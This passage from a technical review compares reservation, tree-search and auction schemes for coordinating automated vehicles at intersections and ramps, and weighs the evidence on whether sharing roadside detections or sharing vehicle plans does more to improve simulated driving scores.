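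The full version had three lanes in each direction, a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, and one car in ten turning. Average delay reached 0.35 s in heavy traffic. To find the lowest possible delay, the team let simulated cars drive through one another. The reservation system's delay was never more than a second above that minimum. With a simulated stop sign, delay was about 3 s above the minimum in light traffic and rose further as traffic increased. Even this stop sign was better than a real one, because the coordinator worked out exactly when each stopped car could go.

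These figures assume that every vehicle drives itself and obeys the coordinator. Cars never had to change lanes before turning, and no pedestrians or cyclists crossed. The traffic lights, unlike many real ones, did not adapt to demand. Cars also ignored other vehicles they sensed inside the junction, because the coordinator's planned near misses would have looked like imminent collisions. Much of the gain comes from removing safety margins that real traffic would still need. Dresner and Stone also extended the system to human drivers by combining reservations with traffic lights.

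*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) notes that experimental demonstrations of this approach are still limited and presents one in which a central controller schedules one-tenth-scale cars so that they cross without stopping.

### Three cars and three orders

First come, first served is simple, but it can waste time. Suppose car A can reach the conflict zone at 0 s, car B on the crossing road at 0.5 s, and car C, behind A, at 1.5 s. Two cars from different roads need 2.5 s between them, and two cars from the same road need 1.5 s. Each car crosses at the later of two times:

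crossing time = max(earliest arrival, previous car's crossing time + required gap)

A car's delay is its crossing time minus its earliest arrival. C cannot overtake A, so only three orders are possible.

| Order | A crosses | B crosses | C crosses | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 s (no delay) | 2.5 s (2.0 s late) | 5.0 s (3.5 s late) | 5.5 s |
| A, C, B | 0 s (no delay) | 4.0 s (3.5 s late) | 1.5 s (no delay) | 3.5 s |
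| B, A, C | 3.0 s (3.0 s late) | 0.5 s (no delay) | 4.5 s (3.0 s late) | 6.0 s |

First come, first served gives the order A, B, C. Letting C follow A directly saves 2 s overall because the zone then switches between roads only once. However, all the remaining delay falls on B, which waits 1.5 s longer than under first come, first served.

B and C could have reached this order by themselves, since C would save 3.5 s if B waited another 1.5 s. Agreements between pairs become less reliable when more cars arrive. Suppose car D is behind B and can reach the zone at 2.0 s. The order with the lowest total delay is now A, C, B, D, at 7 s. If the cars have already settled on A, B, D, C, the total is 9 s. If only D then yields to C, the order becomes A, B, C, D and the total rises to 11 s. C needs B to yield instead, which also delays D by 1.5 s, although D is not part of that agreement. A coordinator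 can calculate the total for all six possible orders and choose the order with the lowest.

### Grouping cars from the same road

Switching between roads also limits how many cars can cross. With the gaps in the example, a steady stream of cars from one road can cross the zone at one every 1.5 s, or 2,400 an hour. If cars from the two roads strictly alternate, the rate falls to 1,440. If they cross in groups of five, it is about 2,100.

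Tachet and colleagues worked out this effect mathematically for two single-lane roads with cars arriving at random. They compared a traffic light on a fixed cycle with two slot systems. One serves cars in order of arrival, and the other groups requests into batches and lets all the cars in a batch from one road cross before those from the other. Batches grow only when cars start to be delayed, so the two slot systems behave alike in light traffic.

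| Arrivals per second | Average delay, fixed light | Average delay, order of arrival | Average delay, batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.49 | 99.8 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s |

Both slot systems cut delays sharply, partly because they take about 1.5 s to switch between roads, compared with 5 to 8 s for the amber phase of a light. But serving cars in order of arrival raised the junction's capacity only slightly above that of the fixed light, so delays stay low only until traffic approaches that limit. Serving cars in batches could double the junction's capacity under the fixed light.

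Beyond this limit, a traffic light can even do better. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016), in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, show with theoretical and realistic examples that signals can outperform reservations. The three-car example suggests how this could happen. If one car from a side road enters a dense stream on the main road, the main-road cars before and after it must be 5 s apart instead of 1.5 s. Every car behind them loses 3.5 s until a gap in the stream absorbs the delay. A traffic light holds the side-road cars back and releases them together, so they interrupt the main road only once.

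### Searching billions of orders

Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, note that the number of possible crossing orders grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so a real-time system cannot check them all to find the best one. *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations for Efficient Multi-vehicle Coordination at Intelligent Intersections* (2025) divides the alternatives to first come, first served into analytical methods, which aim for the best order but can be slow, and heuristics, which are fast but may miss it.

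Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search*, tried to combine the advantages of both. Their program represents the possible orders as a tree, in which each branch adds one more car to an unfinished order. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also proved successful in the game of Go, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an unfinished order that has looked promising so far or that the search has rarely tried.
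2. Add one more car to it.
3. Complete the order with quick rules. Cars in the same lane keep their sequence, and otherwise cars that can arrive earlier tend to go first.
4. Calculate the total delay, using the same formula as in the three-car example, and use it to update the scores of the unfinished orders that led there.

After about a thousand of these steps, which took about 0.1 s on a personal computer, further searching brought little improvement. The program planned a new order every 2 s.

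To see how good these orders were, the team calculated every valid order for 20 cars at a crossing with one lane on each approach. There were almost 10 billion, and the tree search found the 648th best. The order of arrival ranked about 4.6 billionth, near the middle, so in this case it was hardly better than picking a valid order at random.

They then simulated 20 minutes of traffic at a larger junction with three lanes on each of four approaches.

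| Cars per lane and hour | Average delay, order of arrival | Average delay, tree search | Cars through, order of arrival | Cars through, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.3 s | 0.4 s | 589 | 605 |
| 300 | 39.8 s | 1.1 s | 1,095 | 1,168 |
| 450 | 41.7 s | 4.9 s | 1,205 | 1,766 |

At the highest rate, about 1,800 cars should have arrived in 20 minutes, so a third of them did not get through when cars crossed in order of arrival. The 41.7 s figure therefore probably understates how long drivers would have waited. At 150 cars per lane per hour, the better order saved less than a second per car. Optimisation matters most at busy junctions, where the coordinator has many cars to rearrange.

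The simulation assumed that cars share their positions and intentions instantly and completely, that no car changes lanes near the junction, and that cars cross it at constant speed. The team set the gaps at 1.5 s, or 2 s for left turns, slightly larger than necessary to allow for position errors and communication delay. If real vehicles need larger gaps, fewer cars can cross in a given time, whatever the order.

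The protocol between cars and the coordinator can also limit efficiency. In Dresner and Stone's system, the coordinator can only accept or reject a car's request, so it cannot offer a slot to a car that has not requested it. Levin and Rey (2017), in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this protocol has severely limited efficiency in earlier simulations, and propose that the coordinator assign reservations itself. Their formulation also replaces the grid of tiles with the points where paths cross, so the coordinator only has to time cars at a limited number of places.

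Some gains come from letting cars cross together. Jung and Mun's baseline lets one car through at a time. They also simulated a policy that keeps the first car's priority, then goes through the queue and adds every car whose path and timing do not conflict with those already admitted. This policy let 150 cars through an intersection in 100 s, compared with 48 under the baseline, and 114 through a roundabout, compared with 23. A coordinator that used tiles would already get some of this benefit without changing who has priority.

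### Bidding for priority

Adding up each car's delay treats everyone's time as equally valuable, although one passenger may be late for an operation and another on the way home. *Intersection auctions* address this by letting cars bid for crossing slots. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) builds on Dresner and Stone's reservations but replaces the first-come rule, which gives the slot to whoever asks first, no matter how much another driver needs it.

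The three-car example shows how bids could change the order. Suppose A and C value each second at one cent, while B values it at w cents. The order A-B-C then costs 2w + 3.5 cents, A-C-B costs 3.5w cents, and B-A-C costs 6 cents. If w is below about 1.7, the best order is A-C-B, as before. Above that, B should go first. The order of arrival, A-B-C, is never the cheapest, whatever B's time is worth.

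If bids are free in such a system, B has an incentive to exaggerate its value, and the cooperation costs in ETSI's manoeuvre messages have the same weakness. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) studies auctions that remove this incentive. One standard way to do so is to charge each car for the delay it causes others. In the example, B would delay A and C by 3 s each by going first, so it would have to pay 6 cents to save 3.5 s. That is worthwhile only if B values a second at more than about 1.7 cents, which is exactly when B should go first. B therefore gains nothing by misstating its value.

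In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles found that much of the advantage of simple auctions over first come, first served came from a randomising effect that gave longer queues a larger share of the junction's capacity. Better matching of slots to urgent trips may therefore not be the main reason auctions help, and a coordinator could give longer queues more capacity without charging anyone.

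Auctions may also be unfair. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) warns that some vehicles might keep losing and wait indefinitely. A limit on waiting time would prevent this, but people who could afford to bid more would still tend to cross sooner. Whether that is acceptable on a public road is partly a political question.

A coordinator can give emergency vehicles priority without an auction. In Dresner and Stone's version, an ambulance marks its request as an emergency. The coordinator then grants reservations only in lanes where an emergency vehicle is approaching, so the cars ahead of the ambulance can clear its path. Refusing all other cars would create queues that could trap the ambulance.

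### Ramp merging with a single conflict zone

A motorway on-ramp poses the same scheduling problem in a simpler form. Two streams share one conflict zone, and cars in each stream normally keep their order. Ten cars on the ramp and ten in the adjoining motorway lane can merge in 184,756 orders, compared with nearly 10 billion for 20 cars at the four-way crossing. A scheduler can reduce this number further by keeping closely spaced cars together. *Merging Control Strategies of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at Freeway On-Ramps* (2022) describes one strategy of this kind, and another that gives right of way to the whole ramp or main road instead of to individual cars.

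Even so, *Decentralized Cooperative Merging of Platoons of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) observes that most research on merging control does not determine the best sequence. The sequence may matter less at a merge than at a crossing because all the cars end up in the same lane, so a car from the ramp needs roughly the same distance from a main-road car as two main-road cars need from each other. If every gap in the three-car example were 1.5 s, the total delay would be 2.5 s for both A, B, C and A, C, B. The order would still determine which cars wait, but it would not change the total as long as no slot went unused.

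In practice, the gaps are not all equal. A truck coming up the ramp needs more room than a car, and a vehicle that merges slowly makes the one behind it brake. The coordinator can account for these differences when it chooses the order. *Optimal Control-Based Eco-Ramp Merging System for Connected and Automated Electric Vehicles* (2019), for example, selects the sequence that uses the least energy, although its method cannot guarantee the best result for the whole system. A coordinator also helps by assigning times early. A car that learns 300 m before the merge that it must arrive 1.5 s later can slow down slightly, while one that finds out at the end of the ramp may have to stop.

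Jung and Mun's merge simulation illustrates what can happen when nobody assigns the order. Eight automated cars circulated through a merge at which some could not see the others, and the team measured how long they took to complete five rounds. A roadside unit sent shared detections to a varying share of the cars. When few cars received them, collisions were frequent. As more cars received them, collisions became rare, but the cars also slowed down:

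| Share of cars using shared detections | Time for five rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42.1 s |
| 50% | 45.1 s |
| 75% | 61.2 s |
| 100% | 122.2 s |

Jung and Mun attribute the slowdown to caution. Every car learned early about possible conflicts, braked sooner and waited for larger gaps, and none received a message telling it when to go. They suggest adding manoeuvre guidance, but they did not test a coordinator at this merge. The result shows that the cars needed some way to settle the order, which negotiation or a better planner might also have provided. The near tripling of travel time also comes from a small closed loop with perfect communication, so it is not a forecast for a real motorway.

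### Cost, failure, fairness and responsibility

A coordinator needs a computer and radio at each junction, and often sensors too. Dresner and Stone's own group conceded in *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) that the cost of this infrastructure can make their system uneconomical, and proposed a version without a coordinator for small junctions. For busier places, Jung and Mun point out that a roadside unit can share the cabinets, power supply and data connections of existing traffic equipment. Tachet and colleagues' figures suggest that the expense would be easiest to justify at busy junctions. Compared with a fixed light, assigning slots in order of arrival saved about 4 s per car at 0.3 arrivals per second, but more than 90 s at 0.49, when the light was near its limit.

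The coordinator is also a single point of failure. Dresner and Stone limit this risk by giving each junction its own manager, so that a fault affects one junction and not a whole city, and by leaving the driving to the vehicles. A car never enters without a confirmed reservation, so if the coordinator stops responding or a message is lost, cars wait and the failure causes no crash. They would then need another rule for crossing, as they do when a traffic light fails. A software error that gave two cars the same tiles would be more dangerous than an outage, because in this design cars ignore what they sense inside the junction. False reports from vehicles could also cause coordinator errors.

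A breakdown inside the junction is dangerous for the same reason. Dresner and Stone simulated cars that suddenly stopped in the middle of dense automated traffic. If the coordinator did nothing, an average of 28 cars crashed at a junction with three lanes in each direction, and 91 with six. If it stopped granting reservations, the averages fell to 2.6 and 3.2. When it also broadcast an emergency message that every car received, they fell to 1.4 and 1.8. In these simulations, the coordinator learned of the crash immediately.

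From these numbers the two researchers estimated that their system would reduce collisions at junctions by more than 80%. They compared even the 3.2 cars per incident with a single car per crash today, and relied on a US report that attributes over 95% of crashes to driver error. The estimate is cautious about the size of each crash but optimistic about how often crashes would happen, since it assumes that automated drivers would eliminate human error without introducing errors of their own.

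The best order in the three-car example is open to a fairness objection because B bears the entire delay. *Analyzing Traffic Delay at Unmanaged Intersections* (2018) compared crossing rules and found the same trade-off, with a flexible order reducing average delay but making some vehicles wait longer than under order of arrival. Without a limit on waiting time, a car could wait indefinitely. If cars keep arriving behind A every 1.5 s, letting B in delays each of them by 3.5 s, while making B wait for one more car delays B by only another 1.5 s. A coordinator that minimises total delay would therefore hold B back until the stream ended.

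Tachet and colleagues avoid this by capping the number of cars in a batch. If no more than ten cars from one road can cross in a row, B crosses at most 16 s after the first of them. The cap reduces capacity somewhat, since the zone has to switch between roads more often, but their model indicates that capacity stays close to the maximum when the cap is large. The junction's operator has to choose openly how much efficiency to give up for a shorter worst wait, whereas the same kind of choice is built into a priority road, where side-road drivers have to wait for a gap.

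The remaining objection is that responsibility would be unclear if a car followed the coordinator's trajectory and hit another. The carmaker can blame the operator of the junction, and the operator can blame the car's brakes or its position estimate. Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024) narrow the coordinator's role in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*. Their edge server sends each automated car a point on its route and the earliest and latest times it may pass that point. The server can also tell the car which vehicles go before and after it. The car plans its own trajectory within that window and remains responsible for it. They have also tried the server with human-driven cars in public traffic.

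Mertens and Buchholz also let a car reject a request it finds unworkable. The coordinator then cancels the manoeuvre for all the cars and replans, so one refusal can delay them all. Mizdrak and colleagues' Braunschweig cars can also disregard a trajectory that fails their safety checks.

These safeguards leave the final decision on each movement with the vehicle, but they weaken the coordinator's main advantage. A coordinator can schedule crossings a fraction of a second apart only if it can rely on every car to keep to its slot. If cars may plan freely within a window or refuse it, the windows have to be wider, and fewer cars can cross in a given time. The safeguards also don't settle every question of fault. Klimke and colleagues' server instructs cars to deviate from the normal priority rules, so a car on the main road may stop for one from a side street. If a human driver behind it doesn't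 expect the stop and hits the car, investigators would have to decide whether the coordinator, the car or the driver was at fault.

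## Are hidden road users or unknown plans the larger problem?

Coordinators, negotiating cars and cars that decide alone all need to know where other road users are and what they will do next. Advocates of sharing perception and advocates of sharing plans disagree about which gap does more harm. Each side's best experiments include only the problem its method addresses. COOPERNAUT's scenarios included a hidden car that had no radio, while the Mcity merge involved one car whose position the ego vehicle always knew. To compare the two problems, researchers need tests in which both occur and a measure that improves when either is solved.

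### Why detection scores and recordings cannot settle it

Perception sharing can improve detection accuracy, but intent sharing would not, however useful it was, because a broadcast plan adds nothing to the list of detected objects.

Sharing perception can improve detection on average and still introduce a dangerous error. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes errors that shared data fail to correct from errors that shared data introduce. In the second kind, the ego vehicle's own perception was right, but a faulty report or a mistake in combining the data removed an object, misplaced it or added one that does not exist. If the error affects a car on a collision course, the ego vehicle is worse off even though it detects more objects overall.

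Many researchers therefore score the planned path instead. They run the software on recorded sensor data and measure how far its planned path is from the one the recorded driver took. But in most recorded moments the right action is to carry on. If one moment in a hundred calls for hard braking, and the planner misses the correct position by 5 m each time, the average error rises by only 5 cm, although each of those misses could be a crash on the road. The recorded traffic also never reacts to the ego vehicle.

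In *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored five systems both ways. Their simulated benchmark, V2XBench, has 38 types of dangerous situation, in which trucks and vans block the view and pedestrians or cyclists cross unexpectedly. The team's system, AURORA, combines the car's cameras with a roadside unit's and uses a vision-language model to help with planning.

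| System | Average error against the recording | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniMM-V2X | 1.03 m | 49.3 |
| CoDriving | 1.38 m | 56.8 |
| AURORA | 1.60 m | 76.0 |
| AURORA without roadside data | 1.63 m | 52.1 |
| UniV2X | 2.19 m | 33.8 |

UniMM-V2X matched the recorded driver most closely but drove worse than a car that received no shared data. Its low driving score may be partly due to the controller, because the team had to supply one that the system's designers had not chosen. The two AURORA rows do not have this problem, and there roadside data changed the error against the recorded driver by 3 cm and the driving score by 24 points.

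Real recordings have the same weakness. In *CoVLM-Bench*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a planner that predicts a car's position three seconds ahead from one image taken by the car and one taken by a roadside camera. Over 654 examples, its average error was 4.91 m with the correct roadside image, 4.98 m with a roadside image from a different scene, and 5.78 m with no roadside image. Almost all of the apparent benefit therefore came from giving the planner two images, as in its training, whatever the second one showed. The wrong image did shift the predicted positions, by 0.73 m on average, but this barely changed the average error.

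The driving score in a closed-loop test reflects such mistakes, whether the car lacked information about a hidden pedestrian or another car's intention. But the score also depends on the mix of situations tested, and running the test doesn't determine which mix is right. Sharing detections will do better on a benchmark full of pedestrians behind parked vans, while sharing plans or negotiating will do better on one full of cars arriving together at unsigned crossings.

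### Sharing forecasts instead of detections

UniMM-V2X is still worth a closer look because its designers tested sharing at two stages separately. Song, Xia and colleagues, in *UniMM-V2X* (2026), used real recordings of an equipped car and roadside sensors at 28 intersections. At the perception stage, the roadside computer sends the car learned descriptions of the objects it is tracking, along with map elements and a map of occupied space. At the prediction stage, it sends learned descriptions of how it expects those objects to move. The team trained the network with neither, either or both. These are the results for the final design, in which specialised sub-networks handle different tasks and movements:

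| What the roadside shares | Detection score (0 to 1) | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.240 | 1.85 m | 0.24% |
| Detections | 0.427 | 1.72 m | 0.40% |
| Forecasts | 0.238 | 1.52 m | 0.15% |
| Both | 0.422 | 1.49 m | 0.12% |

Sharing detections raised the detection score by more than three-quarters but reduced the path error by only 7%. Sharing forecasts reduced the path error by 18% without changing the detection score. The order was the same without the specialised sub-networks. Song and colleagues conclude that accurate perception does not necessarily lead to good planning, and that vehicles also need to cooperate on prediction.

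The collision rates are weak evidence because the test set is small. The rates the paper lists for rival cooperative methods are multiples of about 0.147%, or one in 680, so the test set probably contains about 680 moments. The rise from 0.24% to 0.40% would then be about one collision.

Information about the future helped more than information about the present, but this does not show that unknown plans are the larger problem. The forecasts come from a roadside observer, not from the vehicles' own planners, so they do not include a driver's route or intentions. They also cover road users that the car cannot see. A forecast for a hidden cyclist addresses both problems at once, so the gain cannot be credited to either one. The result is also measured as distance from a recording, and UniMM-V2X did best on that measure in V2XBench too.

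### MDrive: 225 scenarios in three groups

The broadest closed-loop comparison comes from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles. Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MDrive*, presented a benchmark in May 2026 that runs in the CARLA simulator, with up to eight connected automated vehicles in one scene. Its 225 scenarios fall into three groups:

- **InterDrive** has 46 scenarios from an earlier benchmark for negotiation between vehicles.
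- **Interaction** has 112 scenarios with background traffic that reacts to the cars. A language model wrote 100 of them, ten for each of ten categories such as on-ramp merges, deadlocked intersections, roundabouts and work zones. The other 12 follow the US road safety agency's pre-crash types.
- **V2XPnP** has 67 scenarios that the team rebuilt from recordings of real traffic with V2X equipment.

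In the published findings on Mobility Lab's *MDrive* benchmark, cooperating systems generally did better than single vehicles. Sharing perception improved what the cars perceived but did not always improve how they drove. Negotiation helped overall but did harm in complex and dense traffic. The organisers of a public challenge on the benchmark had expected a simpler pattern, with cooperation helping most where the view is blocked and where traffic merges densely.

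The benchmark's software shows a way to test how perception affects driving. Coscoy and colleagues paired four feature-sharing detectors with the same simple planner, so any difference in driving must come from the detections. In a comparison of two complete systems, the difference could also come from the planners.

The comparison of complete systems includes four single-vehicle planners and two cooperative systems, CoDriving and *CoLMDriver* (2025). CoDriving shares features selected according to the receiver's route, while cars in CoLMDriver negotiate in ordinary language through a large language model. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scores by group. Each cell gives the driving score and then the success rate.

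| System | InterDrive | Interaction | V2XPnP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP (single vehicle) | 83.6 / 67.8% | 75.8 / 55.3% | 71.0 / 58.7% |
| LMDrive (single vehicle) | 56.7 / 27.1% | 57.5 / 29.1% | 71.6 / 69.6% |
| UniAD (single vehicle) | 57.5 / 26.4% | 53.1 / 31.1% | 72.6 / 68.5% |
| VAD (single vehicle) | 57.5 / 23.3% | 48.8 / 27.1% | 67.2 / 66.3% |
| CoDriving (shares perception) | 84.0 / 66.1% | 79.1 / 70.5% | 85.0 / 82.8% |
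| CoLMDriver (negotiates) | 85.3 / 76.9% | 67.9 / 51.9% | 78.3 / 75.4% |

In the InterDrive scenarios, where the difficulty is who goes first, shared perception gave no clear benefit. CoDriving, which shares perception, had a driving score 0.4 points above TCP's and a slightly lower success rate. CoLMDriver, whose cars negotiate, had a success rate nine percentage points higher than TCP's. In the Interaction group, by contrast, CoDriving's success rate was 15 points above TCP's and CoLMDriver's was three points below. On the reconstructed real traffic, both cooperative systems beat every single-vehicle planner, and CoDriving led by a clear margin.

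Perception sharing scored highest in the two groups that hold four-fifths of the scenarios, but the single-vehicle planners differ from one another by far more than the cooperative systems differ from the best of them. In the Interaction group, TCP scored 27 points more than VAD, though neither received messages from other vehicles. CoDriving's 3-point lead over TCP may therefore come from its planner, sensors or training as easily as from the messages it received. CoLMDriver does not isolate the value of sharing plans either, because it shares perception as well as negotiating.

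### CoSel: messages that only choose between a car's own plans

CoSel comes closer to a clean test, because the planner stays the same whatever messages arrive. Li and colleagues trained a planner on the car's own cameras alone and never changed it. Five times a second, the system works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a set of candidate trajectories and marks its favourite. Each candidate combines a path with a speed profile, and one option is always to stop.
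2. A separate network, the predictor, takes detections from the ego vehicle, roadside units and other cars. For each reported road user it estimates the probability that the road user exists and six possible movements over the next four seconds, each with its own probability.
3. A selector with no learned parts works out how likely each candidate is to stay free of collisions.
4. The car drives the planner's favourite if that is safe enough. Otherwise it drives the safe candidate closest to the favourite, which usually means the same path at a lower speed.

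The calculation in step 3 reduces to a short formula. Let e be the probability that a road user exists, and q the total probability of those of its movements that would end in a collision with the candidate. The candidate's chance of staying safe is the product, over all road users, of

1 − e × q

and the selector requires at least 0.7. Suppose that a roadside unit reports a pedestrian behind a kiosk, with e = 0.9, and that 60% of the likely movements lead into the ego vehicle's path. The favourite then has a chance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the selector rejects it. A slower candidate that collides in only 10% of the movements reaches 0.91 and passes.

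The same formula applies to plans. Suppose a visible car is waiting in a side street and the predictor gives it a 35% chance of pulling out in front of the ego vehicle. Its factor is 0.65, so the ego vehicle has to slow down. If the waiting car reports that it will stay put, q falls to zero and the ego vehicle can continue. A newly reported hidden road user can only rule candidates out, because its factor is never above 1, whereas a plan can also bring a candidate back. This matches the results with real cars, where shared detections made CooperDrive's vans stop earlier and intent messages at Mcity gave the driver more time to go.

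CoSel relies fully on a plan only if the sender is stationary or the plan ends in a stop, because a car can stop regardless of what others do. Whether a car can keep moving depends on other traffic, so CoSel uses a plan to keep moving only as another input to the predictor. The Mcity rule used intent more broadly, relying on a moving car to stay within a speed limit it had announced.

#### Roadside detections

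Li and colleagues tested CoSel on 85 combinations of route and scenario from V2Xverse, in which one roadside unit assists one car. The planner alone had a driving score of 57.6. The score rose to 62.9 when the selector checked its choices for safety against the car's own detections, without any radio communication. Adding the roadside unit's detections raised it to 70.7.

That last gain of 7.8 points is the best available estimate of how much hidden or missed road users lower the score in this benchmark, since the planner, selector and routes were identical. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 15.5. The setting also favors roadside detection, because the simulated unit is always 12 m ahead of the car, as in the original V2Xverse tests.

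The team also replaced the predictor with the assumption that every road user keeps a constant velocity, and the score fell from 70.7 to 66.5. Better predictions of how road users would move therefore added 4.2 points, while knowing about more road users added 7.8, but the difference between these gains is well within the noise. True plans might have added more than the learned forecasts did. Still, this is one of the few experiments that vary the two kinds of information separately in the same car.

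In 303 episodes, road users that only the roadside unit reported made the planner's first choice too risky. In 73% of these, the car's own detections confirmed the conflict within six seconds, typically 1.4 s later. So the roadside unit usually gave earlier notice of a danger the car would have found anyway. At V2Xverse's speed limit of 8 m/s, a car travels 11 m in 1.4 s.

A further 72 scenarios were designed to make the roadside data decisive. In 40 of them, a pedestrian steps out from behind a kiosk, truck or van. CoSel collided in 17 scenarios and CoDriving in 19. Most of CoSel's collisions with these pedestrians occurred where the person entered the lane about a second after coming into view, which is slightly less time than a full stop takes. All pedestrians were then erased from the car's own images and lidar points, so that only the roadside unit could report them. CoSel's collisions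 rose to 19 and CoDriving's to 32, while the planner alone had 50. Without the roadside detections, CoSel collided in 51.

The drop from 51 to 19 is large, but it measures how much a second source of perception helps a car that cannot detect pedestrians itself. That condition is harsher and rarer than a van blocking part of the view.

#### Messages between cars

On MDrive, CoSel's cars also send one another their detections, states and plans. Where two paths conflict, all cars compute the same order from the shared states. The car with the earlier estimated arrival at the conflict zone goes first, and a fixed number breaks ties. The other car treats the zone as an obstacle until the first has passed. In the 158 scenarios of the InterDrive and Interaction groups, cars waited in this way 409 times.

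The InterDrive scenarios are built around which vehicle goes first. In them, 21 of 175 cars collided with another vehicle when messages between vehicles were off, and 8 did when they were on. That is 7.4 fewer per 100 cars, with an interval from 1.1 to 13.9. The messages helped here, although shared perception alone had not helped CoDriving.

It is unknown how much of that was due to plans, because Li and colleagues switched detections, plans and the yielding order on and off together. The order may account for most of it. With the order, a car that knows another car's position, speed and route can determine that it should wait, even without knowing what trajectory the other will drive.

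The version without messages is also a weak baseline. In the paper's breakdown of infractions, 7.1 cars per 100 collided with another vehicle when the planner ran without the selector, compared with 12 per 100 for CoSel with its messages off, so the selector increased collisions when it had no messages. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement from 21 to 8 only undid that harm, though the two sets of figures use slightly different counts.

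In the Interaction group, collisions between vehicles rose from 5.7 per 100 cars with the planner alone to 7.0 with CoSel's messages. Collisions with static objects fell from 5.7 to 0.9, because a roadside lidar reported cones, barriers and debris that the cars' detectors had not been trained to recognise. These objects were often in plain view. Failing to recognise them is a different problem from a blocked line of sight, and a better detector in the car might solve it without radio.

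### Braking for what the car could already see

Better shared perception often fails to improve driving, possibly because of how planners learn. Like COOPERNAUT, most of the systems in these comparisons learn by imitating an expert driver, usually a program with complete information about the simulated scene. Such a planner can learn to use a roadside report only from moments when the expert reacted to something that was in the report but that the car's own sensors missed.

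Li and colleagues counted these moments in training data they collected with V2Xverse's own scripts. In the 149 routes they analysed, the expert program braked for 7,158 identifiable causes. They classed a cause as visible if at least four corners of the box around it were visible from the car.

| Cause of braking | Number |
|---|---|
| Visible to the ego vehicle when braking began | 6,992 (97.7%) |
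| Visible only to a roadside unit | 106 |
| Visible to neither | 60 |

Only 36 of the 106 were ahead of the car, and in each of these the car had seen the same road user at least four seconds earlier and lost it for a single frame. The 33 cases that lasted were vehicles and cyclists approaching from behind, or pedestrians beside or behind the car. In the data, the expert never braked for longer than a moment for something ahead that only the roadside unit could see.

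A planner trained on such data can match the expert using only its own cameras, so training does not push it to use roadside reports, and the extra input is at best harmless. An earlier version of the team's planner behaved this way. Its chosen speed changed about as much when it was given roadside detections from an unrelated moment as when it was given the right ones. In closed-loop tests, a planner trained with roadside features scored 6.7 points lower than one trained without them, though their training schedules also differed.

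MDrive found that shared perception does not always improve planning, but this may be because the planner never learned to use information that was useful. COOPERNAUT did learn to use shared information, in training scenarios that Cui and colleagues built so that the outcome depended on it. CoSel avoids the problem by applying shared information through a rule.

The same reasoning should apply to plans. A planner would learn to use another car's broadcast plan only from moments when the plan contradicted what the car's visible movement suggested. Those moments may be just as scarce, since most drivers on ordinary roads do what they appear to be about to do, but nobody seems to have counted them.

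The 97.7% does not estimate how often hidden road users matter in real traffic, because it comes from one simulator's routes. The team did not repeat the count on the training set that V2Xverse's makers released. The expert program also brakes for dangers it knows about, not for blind spots that might hide one. A careful human slows down beside a parked van because someone might step out, and such braking has no visible cause to count. Visibility also overstates perception, since a detector can miss an object in full view. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not prove that retraining cannot work. It shows only that this data lacks the examples retraining would need.

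### What else moves the scores

A rerun of CoDriving shows how much these comparisons depend on factors other than the messages vehicles share. In the paper that introduced CoDriving, sharing raised its driving score on V2Xverse from 33.8 to 77.2, while the single-vehicle planner TCP scored 47.5. When Li and colleagues ran the released versions on their own selection of V2Xverse routes, CoDriving scored 59.1 with sharing and 55.8 without, and TCP scored 66.7.

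The benefit of sharing fell from 43 points to 3, and the single-vehicle planner overtook both. Different routes explain some of this. TCP also scored high because it was cautious. It ended blocked or out of time on 41 of the 85 routes, so it had fewer chances to hit anything. Neither the 43-point nor the 3-point gain can be used to measure the value of shared perception.

The controller, which turns a planned path into steering, throttle and braking, also matters. When Li and colleagues ran CoDriving with their own controller, it scored 39.4 on the 77 routes it finished. The change lowered its score by about 20 points, more than twice what roadside detections added to CoSel, even though the controller has nothing to do with cooperation.

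On MDrive, CoSel's planner had an average driving score of 82.2 without communication, about the same as the 82.7 for CoDriving, the best earlier cooperative system. CoLMDriver scored 77.2. With its selector and messages, CoSel reached 85.8. The CoDriving and CoLMDriver scores come from separate runs by Coscoy and colleagues.

Li and colleagues ran every method once. Simulated traffic varies from run to run, so small differences between systems could reverse if the runs were repeated. The confidence intervals reflect variation between routes, not between repeats of the same route.

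Messages in these tests also arrive on time, complete and with accurate positions. Li and colleagues assume ideal communication and list delay and position errors as untested. These errors might affect the two kinds of message differently. If a detection arrives half a second late, it gives a moving car's old position, but a plan for the next few seconds still covers the current moment.

Evidence from real roads does not fill the gap. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications and found that evaluation still relies mainly on simulation, curated benchmarks and tests against recordings. Qu and colleagues rightly kept the planner unchanged in their two vans, but they only compared results with and without shared detections.

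### Four versions of the same car

The experiment that would settle the matter is simple to describe. Take one planner and run it in the same scenarios four times, switching shared detections and shared plans on and off independently:

| | Plans off | Plans on |
|---|---|---|
| **Detections off** | A | B |
| **Detections on** | C | D |

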